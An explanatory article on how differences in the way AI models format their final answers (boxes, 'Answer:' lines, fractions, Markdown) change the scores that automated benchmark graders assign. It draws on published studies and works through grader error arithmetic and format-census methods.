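# How differences in answer formatting between AI providers affect automated benchmark scores

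## How a grader turns a response into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles some kind of task. For example, the MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each question comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers take to be correct. A grader is a program, or a language model with a prompt, that checks a response against the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The score is usually the share of responses marked right.

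Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes an older grading method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer option, which leaves no text to interpret. Since about 2024, the standard for models trained to follow instructions has been to let the model write a full response and then have a program find the answer in it. Formatting matters here because models from different providers (the companies that train and release them) end their responses in different ways, and a grader may handle some of these better than others.

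### One answer, three responses

Suppose three models correctly answer a probability question whose reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. The first ends its response with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`, where `\boxed` draws a frame around the answer and `\dfrac` prints a slightly larger fraction. The second ends with "Answer: 0.5" and the third with "so the probability is 1/2". A teacher would see at once that all three are right, but a program has to work it out in steps.

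The grader first extracts the part of the response that it will treat as the final answer. Most graders rely on an answer wrapper, the marking that shows where the answer is. The code of AISBench, a benchmarking toolkit, searches for the word "answer" followed by a colon and takes the rest of the line. It gets `0.5` from the second response and an empty string from the other two. Example code in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match* takes the contents of the last box instead, so it finds only the first response's answer. Each program therefore misses two of the three correct answers before doing any mathematics.

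A grader can look for the right wrapper and still extract the wrong answer. A function published by Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, reads a box only as far as the first closing brace. This works for `\boxed{42}`, but in `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}` the first closing brace comes right after the 1, so the function keeps only `\dfrac{1`. The third response has no wrapper, so a grader has to search its sentences for something that looks like an answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a nearly identical case, in which the leaderboard's old grader extracted nothing from a response ending "So it's \frac{1}{9}".

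If a more flexible extractor finds `\dfrac{1}{2}`, `0.5` and `1/2`, normalisation then rewrites the answers into a common form. AG2's *is_equiv* describes the comparison function of the MATH benchmark as ignoring formatting differences in units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX. Changing `\dfrac` to `\frac` makes the first answer match the reference character for character, and a rule for slashes does the same for the third. Converting `0.5` to a fraction takes arithmetic. One copy of such code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software, uses a special rule that replaces an answer of exactly `0.5` with `\frac{1}{2}`. The rule does not apply to `0.50`.

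The third step is comparison. The simplest method checks whether the two normalised strings are identical. Symbolic equivalence uses computer algebra to accept any expression with the same mathematical value. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face's Math-Verify library does this by converting the extracted answer into an expression for the algebra package SymPy before comparing it with the reference.

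| End of the response | Box reader extracts | "Answer:" reader extracts | Normalised form, if extracted | Same string as the reference? | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | nothing | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | yes |
| `Answer: 0.5` | nothing | `0.5` | `0.5` | only with a special rule | yes |
| `so the probability is 1/2` | nothing | nothing | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes, if slashes become `\frac` | yes |

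An answer that extraction misses gets no credit, however good the comparison method is. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, a page on how that research organisation runs the hardest MATH problems, describes three ways of comparing answers: a normalised string match, a symbolic check that accepts 5/2 for 2.5, and a model judge, which is a language model that grades the answer. But a response gets no points unless it gives its answer after "ANSWER:". Under that rule, the first and third models score zero on our question whichever comparison is used.

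A grader's fallback is what it does when it cannot extract an answer. In mathematics the usual fallback is to mark the response wrong, as the AISBench and NVIDIA code does in effect. Multiple-choice benchmarks are often less strict. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the released grading code of eight benchmarks for models that take images as well as text. Six of them produce a verdict anyway, for instance by choosing an option at random or the option whose spelling is closest to the response. In one example, the question is whether an industrial part is defective, and the model replies "The object is a nail." The grader matches this to "Yes" because they share letters, and scores it correct.

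### The arithmetic of grader error

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts responses marked wrong into three groups. In a model error, the answer is incorrect. In a grader error, the answer is correct but the grader rejects it. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective. The arithmetic here concerns the grader and assumes the reference answers are correct.

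Let *a* be a model's true accuracy. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, the share of its correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and *w* the false acceptance rate, the share of its wrong or missing answers that the grader marks right. Then, on average,

observed score = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first term counts correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for model judges, and the algebra also applies to graders written in code. The paper also shows that the measured score is too high when a model's true accuracy is below *w*/(*r* + *w*) and too low when it is above. With *r* at 10% and *w* at 30%, the crossover is at 75%.

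For rule-based grading of mathematics, setting *w* to zero is a reasonable simplification. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, so *r* is between 7% and 14%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances. Some checkers do accept wrong answers, such as one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

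Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but format their answers differently. Because of formatting, the grader rejects 18 (2%) of the first model's correct answers and 72 (8%) of the second's. The first model then scores 88.2% and the second 82.8%, a gap of 5.4 points between two models that are equally good at the task. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements is noise, so most readers would take 5.4 points as a real difference.

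False rejections can also change the order of the models. If the second model had a true accuracy of 92% and its false rejection rate were still 8%, it would score 84.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 88% and a false rejection rate of 2% would score higher, at 86.2%. To match that score, the second model would need a true accuracy of about 93.7%, nearly six points above the other model's.

If the grader had rejected 8% of correct answers from both models, the scores would have been 84.6% and 81.0%, which are lower than the true scores and slightly closer together, but in the right order. Grading errors can reorder the models when the error rate differs between them, but otherwise they mostly just lower every score. A grader's average error rate is therefore of little use for comparing providers, because it doesn't show whether the rate differs between them.

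A judge's error rate can differ greatly between one model's responses and another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because the judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's responses than in Qwen's. Fiedler does not trace this to formatting, so the case shows that unequal error rates can reverse a ranking, but not how often formatting causes them.

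Hasan and Lwowski ran a test closer to formatting. They stored the responses of five small open-weight models to an industrial inspection benchmark and changed only the grader's fallback. Three models wrote clean option letters, and their scores did not change. The other two often described the picture or answered in words, and they scored 21 and 22 points higher when the grader guessed the closest option than when it marked such responses wrong. The error here comes largely from *w*, which is close to zero for some models and large for others. Even so, changing the fallback alone produced no robust change in the ranking, partly because the strongest model kept its lead. Unequal errors can reverse a ranking only when the models are close enough.

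If *r* and *w* are known, the formula can be solved for true accuracy, which is (observed score − *w*)/(1 − *r* − *w*). Dividing the 82.8% above by 0.92 gives the original 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs separate error rates for each model, so people have to check a sample of each model's responses. When Fiedler applied one shared pair of rates to both models in the biology comparison, the estimates got worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind.

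### Differences that do not come from the grader

Two published scores for one model can differ for reasons unrelated to grading. The cleanest way to isolate the grader's effect is to score the same stored responses with a different grader and compare the results, as Hasan and Lwowski did. Running the model again can introduce other differences, which Epoch AI reviewed in an analysis of the whole benchmarking process.

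The prompt is the most obvious source of variation in scores. Epoch AI compared four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond, and each worded the task differently. Two ask for a last line of the form "Answer:" plus a letter, one asks only for the letter, and one specifies no format. Yet when Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures (which control how random a response is), average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Prompts used to affect scores more on simple tests like this one, and they still affect scores on complex tests.

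On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and feeds back the results, affects the score more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A test suite runs the code that the model wrote, so no answer wrapper is involved.

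The effects of a token limit can be mistaken for a formatting problem. A token is a short piece of text, and a token limit cuts a response off at a given length. If the response is cut off before its final line, the grader finds no answer, just as it would if the answer were in formatting it didn't recognize. gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI found some companies serving it with lower limits.

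Those companies are hosts, meaning they only run someone else's model and sell access to it. OpenAI is the provider of gpt-oss-120b because it trained and released the model. Epoch AI and others, however, call hosts "providers" or "API providers". The distinction mainly matters for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can serve. Based on Epoch AI's chart, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond at some hosts and below 40% at others. Epoch AI had counted failed requests as wrong answers, and some hosts returned errors, empty responses or responses cut short.

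In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores, which were 93.3% at most hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so the formatting of fractions and decimals did not cause these differences. Azure had been running old serving software that ignored the requested level of reasoning effort and used the medium setting for every request. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

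Scores for the same model still differ between hosts, sometimes because of the host's formatting rather than the model's. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares each host with an installation of the official weights that it runs itself. On a test of tool calling, which requires the model to send correctly structured commands to other software, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on that installation and 22% on some hosts, because hosts parse and format the commands differently. A grader would receive malformed output, which readers of the score could easily attribute to the model's formatting habits.

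## Finding out how each provider's models write

Anyone grading several providers' models with one program would benefit from a table showing which answer wrapper each model uses, how it writes fractions and whether it adds units. Researchers have measured many differences in style between models, but mostly in essays and chat. None of the four studies below reports, provider by provider, how often models write `\frac{1}{2}` rather than 1/2. They do show that the differences in style are large and change from one version to the next, so counting the formats in each model's answers is safer than relying on a provider's reputation.

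### What researchers have measured

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). On responses held out from training, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

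Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the model, since accuracy fell only to 95.1% when the researchers removed punctuation and markup. To isolate formatting, they replaced the words with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown, the markup that chat programs turn into headings, bold text and lists. The classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. Counts of Markdown elements per response suggest which differences it was using. Many of Claude's responses had no bold text or headings, while the other four models used them more often. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold, and Gemini used much more italic text than the rest.

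Bold text can affect a grader that searches for the word "answer" followed by a colon. If a model writes `**Answer:** 12`, where the asterisks mark bold, the text after the colon is `** 12`. If it writes `**Answer**: 12`, the asterisks separate the word from the colon, so the grader finds no match.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) reports formatting rates for 12 models from five providers. Each model wrote several essays, usually ten, of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question). Freeburg counted headings, bullet points, bold text, numbered lists and em dashes. The table gives the results for ten of the models. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models are closed, and the DeepSeek and Meta models have open weights.

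| Provider | Model | Markdown features per 1,000 words | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 |
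| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

OpenAI's own models cover the whole range of Markdown use in the table. "OpenAI's models use a lot of Markdown" would have been right for GPT-4.1 but wrong for GPT-5.4. The table also shows only default behavior. When Freeburg added a sentence asking for plain prose, 11 of the 12 models used no Markdown in their essays and the other used almost none. Em dashes were harder to remove. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words after an explicit instruction not to use them, so a prompt does not reliably keep a particular character out of the output.

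*SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the features that matter for grading mathematics. It describes each text by 97 typographic features, 24 of which concern mathematics and LaTeX. One is the share of inline formulas written between dollar signs rather than between `\(` and `\)`. Others record how often a model writes fractions with `\frac` and sizes brackets with `\left` and `\right`, and whether Greek letters and operators appear as LaTeX commands or as Unicode characters. Another feature covers boxed expressions.

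However, Zhang and colleagues used these features to build a classifier that separates model text from human text, not one provider's text from another's. It reaches an average AUROC of 0.983 across 17 open and closed models released between December 2022 and May 2026. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen model text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. The appendices define every feature but give no values by model or provider. Someone could compute these values from the roughly 321,000 responses in the released dataset, though its mathematical part consists of short replies to forum questions, not benchmark answers.

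Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each model's text and tested it on text from the other models. The one trained on GPT-4o mini scored between 0.848 and 0.972 on later flagship models, but only 0.593 to 0.682 on models from before 2024. They take this as a sign that recent models from different providers are converging on a shared surface style. This may not help people who write graders much, because two models can both differ from human writers by using LaTeX everywhere and still put different delimiters around a formula or different wrappers around the answer.

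Providers also remain easy to tell apart in prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 providers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right provider for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight. The three most accurate judges based their explanations partly on punctuation, associating GPT with curly quotation marks, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight ones, and Claude with spaces around dashes. These associations come from the judges' explanations, not from counts of punctuation, and none of the texts was mathematical.

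Some formatting habits are hard to see on a screen. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F*, a user named Patrik reported that the model had begun to put the narrow no-break space (U+202F) in headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose. On Patrik's computer it appeared about a fifth as wide as a normal space. A second user had the same problem and got around it by telling the model not to use the character. Other users suspected contaminated training data or a watermark, but nobody from OpenAI explained it in the thread. A program that compares strings treats "5 cm" with a narrow space and "5 cm" with an ordinary space as different answers. The reports don't establish how often the model used the character.

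### Where the habits come from and why they change

A base model is a language model trained to continue text from the web and other sources. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example responses and rewarding the kinds of response that people or programs prefer. Most formatting habits seem to form in post-training. When Sun and colleagues removed everything but the Markdown from the responses of four small open-weight assistants, their classifier identified which model wrote each one 77.7% of the time. For the base versions of the same models, it was right 38.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

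Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of the training examples by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. These results concern style as a whole, but there is little reason to think formatting is an exception.

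Post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's writing habits. Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five open-weight models and found that the average detection score rose from 0.771 to 0.917 after tuning. The rise was largest for OLMo 3 7B, from 0.709 to 0.958, while Llama 2 7B hardly changed. Freeburg found that Markdown use fell in Llama 3.1 8B, from 28 features across ten essays in the base version to five in the tuned version. Nobody outside the companies can repeat these comparisons on the leading closed models, because their base versions are not public.

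A model's training examples sometimes come from a competitor's model. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three most accurate judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. Desai and colleagues call the pattern consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained on Claude's outputs. Rewards in training probably also affect formatting. When a program checks a model's answers to mathematics problems, the model can be rewarded for using the wrapper the program expects, which may be why Alibaba's Qwen models often box their answers without being asked.

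Chat templates probably also influence how a model writes. A chat template is a fixed layout that turns a conversation into the single string the model reads, with markers for each speaker's turn and sometimes a default system prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's early template added little structure, which would explain why tuning left the model's typography almost unchanged. They did not test a template separately from the rest of post-training.

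Providers also choose formats to suit the software that will display them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says that GPT-5 leaves Markdown out of its final answers by default when developers call it through the API, the interface for other programs, because their applications may not support it. In *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that GPT-5 wrote equations as plain text, while the GPT-4 series had marked up its LaTeX. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that the latest Claude models default to LaTeX for mathematics. Unless the prompt asks for something else, a recent Claude model would probably write one half as `\frac{1}{2}` and GPT-5 would probably write it as 1/2, though neither company publishes how often its models use each format.

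These choices can change over time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns developers that earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat and that Fable 5.1 tends to underuse them, so old instructions against formatting may now remove structure that a response needs. Anthropic also rewrote Claude's system prompt. According to *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), the Fable 5 prompt discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, while the Fable 5.1 prompt relaxes the rule and explains it. A new system prompt can change the format of responses even when the model stays the same.

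### Taking a format census

A format census counts the forms in which each model writes its answers. The basic procedure is to run the same few hundred questions on every model, store the responses and tabulate the forms. The census should cover every model in the comparison, not just one per provider, because models from the same provider can write differently. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

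The questions should come from the benchmark being scored, and the prompt should be the one used in the real evaluation. Anthropic advises developers that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the response, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes that model as highly steerable on format. Answers collected with a different prompt could therefore be formatted differently from those in the evaluation. A second run without any format instruction is still useful because it shows which format a model is likely to use when it ignores the instruction.

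Not every model can be given the same settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says to omit temperature and the related setting top_p, which the models do not support. This probably matters little for a census. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish responses that Llama 3.1 8B had generated with different sampling methods, and their accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, where chance is 50%. It is sensible to use the evaluation's settings and to record them along with the model version, host, system prompt, reasoning effort and token limit. The responses should come through the API, since a chat application may add its own system prompt.

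The stored text must contain the exact characters the model produced. Copying from a chat window is unreliable because the window may have typeset the LaTeX and hidden the delimiters. The table below shows one way to organise the count.

| What to record | Forms to count separately | Count among |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrapper | `\boxed{...}`; a line beginning "Answer:"; `<answer>` tags; bold text; no wrapper | all complete responses |
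| Delimiter | `$...$`; `\(...\)`; `\[...\]`; none | answers containing mathematics |
| Fraction | `\frac{1}{2}`; `\dfrac{1}{2}`; `1/2`; `(1)/(2)`; `½` | answers given as fractions |
| Decimal | `0.5`; `.5`; `0.50`; comma as decimal mark | answers given as decimals |
| Unit | absent; plain text; inside `\text{...}`; a symbol such as % or ° | questions whose answer has a unit |
| Unusual characters | narrow no-break space; Unicode minus sign; zero-width characters | all complete responses |

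It also helps to record whether a model gave a fraction or a decimal when either would do, because a model that never had occasion to write a fraction hasn't shown which form it tends to use. *SurfacePrint* sets features that are shares to 0.5 when there is nothing to count. This is convenient for a classifier, but in a census it would look as if the model used each form half the time. "Not applicable" therefore needs its own entry, and so do responses that the token limit cut off.

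The count should treat the final answer separately from the working. Most of the studies above describe whole texts, but a grader usually compares only a few characters near the end. A model may use `\frac` throughout a derivation and then finish with "the probability is 1/2".

Models also wrap answers in ways that few people would think to put in a table. The parser in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) accepts `<14>`, `\boxed<Paris>` and `<boxed>Paris</boxed>`, and it removes the extra label from `\boxed{Answer: 12}`. If there is no box, it searches the text for an answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, this parser scored one model 77.1 percentage points higher than strict scoring did. In that extreme case, a table with only the expected wrappers would have missed most of the model's answers.

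A practical way to find such forms is to write a search pattern for each known one and then read every response that matches none of them. Each new form gets its own pattern, and the search is repeated. Someone should also read a sample of the responses that did match, because a pattern for "Answer:" will also match that text in the middle of the working. A short program can find unusual characters without a list written in advance, by listing every character outside the basic keyboard set and counting the responses that contain it.

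### What 300 responses can establish

Suppose that a model never uses a certain form in 300 responses. The form might still be rare rather than absent. If its true rate is *p*, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* responses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

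For *n* = 300 the result is 0.99%, so the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The common shortcut 3/*n* gives almost the same figure. If the grader cannot read the form, a rate below 1% lowers the model's score by less than one point. Lambert treats a gap of about that size between two companies' announcements as noise. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses.

If the form does turn up, the sample gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If 15 of 300 responses (5%) give the answer in bold with no wrapper, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 8%. If all answers in that form are correct and the grader misses them, the model's score could be about 3 to 8 points too low. That range is too wide to correct the published score, though it does show that the grader needs another rule.

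The 300 questions must also include enough of each answer type. If only 60 of them have fractions as answers, then never seeing `\dfrac` in the responses puts its rate among fraction answers below about 5%, not 1%. It is better to include extra questions of the rarer answer types and report each type separately. Running 100 questions three times doesn't give 300 independent responses, because a model is likely to format the same answer the same way each time.

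The bound holds only for the model version, prompt and kind of question in the census. A new release needs a new count, which can start with 60 responses. A sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given form that makes up 5% of the new model's answers.

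## Wording the answer instruction

The answer instruction is the part of the prompt that specifies how a model should present its final answer. Evaluators have four main options. They can give every model the same instruction, ask each model for the format it normally uses, accept answers marked in any of several ways, or force responses into a fixed structure such as JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read easily.

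### Choosing what to ask for

Giving every model the same instruction is the simplest option and the easiest to reproduce. The instruction should specify exactly what may go inside the wrapper. *Projected Distillation* (2026) uses a different instruction for each type of answer. Responses to grade-school word problems must end with a line containing four hash signs and a number without units, words or commas. For competition problems, the answer must be in a box containing only a number or a simplified expression.

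A small detail in a shared instruction can hurt one model and barely affect another. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrated the answer format with the character 甲, which begins a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C. Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model copied the example and answered with characters from that series instead of option letters. It scored 58.2% and came last. When the prompt named the letters A to D and gave no example, the model scored 83.9% and came first among the models tested at the time. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 responses to the faulty prompt.

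The grader also has to accept the format that the instruction specifies. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a trial run that tested whether a misleading hint lowers accuracy. The prompt required a source marker, which the grader treated as part of the answer. Accuracy appeared to fall from 38.5% without a hint to zero with a wrong one, but after the marker was deleted, all 800 responses were correct. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompt required a final answer line, but the grader took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. This penalised models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong, and gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

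Asking each model for its usual format avoids some of these problems. *CoRE* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-Math models only the question, because they box their answers anyway, and adds a boxing instruction for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, which score near zero without one. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) offers some support for this approach. It found that how well a prompt format works for one model only weakly predicts how well it works for another, so any single format may favour some models. However, with different prompts the models no longer take quite the same test, and an evaluator can easily spend more effort on one model's prompt than on another's. A model may also still receive a formatting instruction when the evaluator sends only the question. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, points out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chat template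 adds a system message asking for a box.

The third option keeps a common instruction but lets the grader accept other wrappers. Lyu compared three open-weight base models with four versions of them trained further by reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher when answers were graded with extractors from public code. The improvement was only 4.0 points when the same responses were graded with an extractor that accepted an answer in a box or stated in the text. Most of the apparent improvement came from the trained models boxing more of their answers. Asking for a box reduced the share of the improvement due to formatting only from 86% to 79%, so a clear instruction did not make up for a narrow grader. However, accepting more wrappers increases the risk of extracting the wrong piece of text.

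### The Qwen3 experiment

In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why their MATH-500 scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models were 20 to more than 40 points below the published ones. They tested four model sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking mode off. Each model answered questions from MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 16 times each. They compared an instruction to put the answer in a box, an instruction to end with a line beginning "Answer:", and no instruction.

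With the box instruction, or with no answer instruction, the grader looked for a boxed answer and checked it using the MATH benchmark's comparison function. With the "Answer:" instruction, the grader looked for that line and required an exact string match. The combined scores in the table weight each of the three benchmarks by its number of questions.

| Model | MATH-500, box | MATH-500, no instruction | MATH-500, "Answer:" | Combined, box | Combined, "Answer:" | Combined, "Answer:", boxed answers restored |
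|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 78.9% | 39.1% | 74.7% | 35.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 52.9% | 77.1% | 48.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 52.8% | 76.1% | 48.4% | 51.1% |

Leaving out the box instruction made little difference on MATH-500, which fits with Qwen3 boxing its answers by default. The "Answer:" condition lowered every model's score by at least 20 points.

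Some of the lost answers were correct but in the wrong format. Sang and colleagues found a correct boxed answer that the "Answer:" extractor had missed in 18.1% of all the 4B model's responses, but in only 2.7% of the 32B model's. The larger models seem to have been better at switching formats. Counting these answers as correct closes nearly half of the 4B model's gap to the box condition, but only about a tenth of the 32B model's, which leaves the 32B model 25 points behind.

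Sang and colleagues think the "Answer:" instruction also made the models reason worse. That may be true, but the instruction and the grader changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Exact string matching could account for part of the remaining gap, since *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) found that changing only how answers were matched moved scores by 18 to 23 points on other Qwen3 responses to MATH-500. It doesn't explain the AIME results well, because AIME answers are whole numbers. The 32B model still fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on the 2025 competition, so either it solved fewer problems or it wrote some answers in a form that neither search recognised, such as `**Answer**: 12`.

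A better test would keep the two instructions but grade every response with one program that accepts both wrappers, and have someone read a sample of the responses in which the program found no answer. Huang and colleagues' most dramatic result has the same weakness as the Qwen3 comparison. One model's score on a civics exam rose from 20.8% to 93.9% when they changed both the prompt, from a bare question to one with a box instruction, and the grader, from a search for option letters to a box extractor.

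### Evidence from other providers

The Qwen3 experiment covers one provider's open-weight models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including leading closed ones, from many providers on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The models received a common instruction to answer with a JSON list or one answer per line, without numbering or Markdown. The grader compared answers by position, so a missing or extra line could cause it to mark all the later answers wrong.

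Sánchez and colleagues then graded the models again with a more forgiving parser. The score combines exact matches with a measure of overlapping characters. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 49.6 to 56.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2, so Gemini overtook GPT. The competition has only 14 tasks, too few to say which of those two models is better. On Linguini, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, GPT's lead over Gemini shrank from 18.0 points to 0.7. The parser was developed using Linguini, so it may work unusually well there. Still, strict grading clearly lowers some leading closed models' scores more than others'.

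*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested five answer formats on four open-weight models from four providers, using seven question-answering benchmarks. The average difference between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 76.3 for Phi-4. When asked for JSON without Markdown, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its responses with a Markdown code fence, a row of backticks that marks a block of code. The grader could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's responses, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Removing the fence would probably have made many more of the responses readable. Mehta limited responses to 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning or extra markup, so the differences could be smaller in an ordinary evaluation.

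### Enforcing a format

Some APIs and serving programs can force a model to produce valid JSON. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required structure, so the model can only output one of the remaining tokens. Asking for JSON in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it.

A fixed structure makes grading easier, especially when an answer has several parts. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, uses named fields and lists the allowed values where they are known in advance. Only 26 of its 228 fields contain free text. Normalising the wording on those questions would turn 20 of 458 wrong answers into right ones. But a correctly structured answer can still be wrong, and producing the structure may make wrong answers more likely.

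*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when a prompt requests a format, with and without enforcement of that format. It tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic questions. The grader looked for a correct answer even when the structure was invalid, so the losses should mostly be wrong answers rather than formatting errors. For six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points. With enforcement, the losses were 2.3 to 8.7 points. Most of the statistically significant losses appeared with the request alone.

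The closed models in the study did better, with some exceptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points when asked for a format and 8.0 when forced to use one. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with enforced JSON but lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 with enforced XML, where it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

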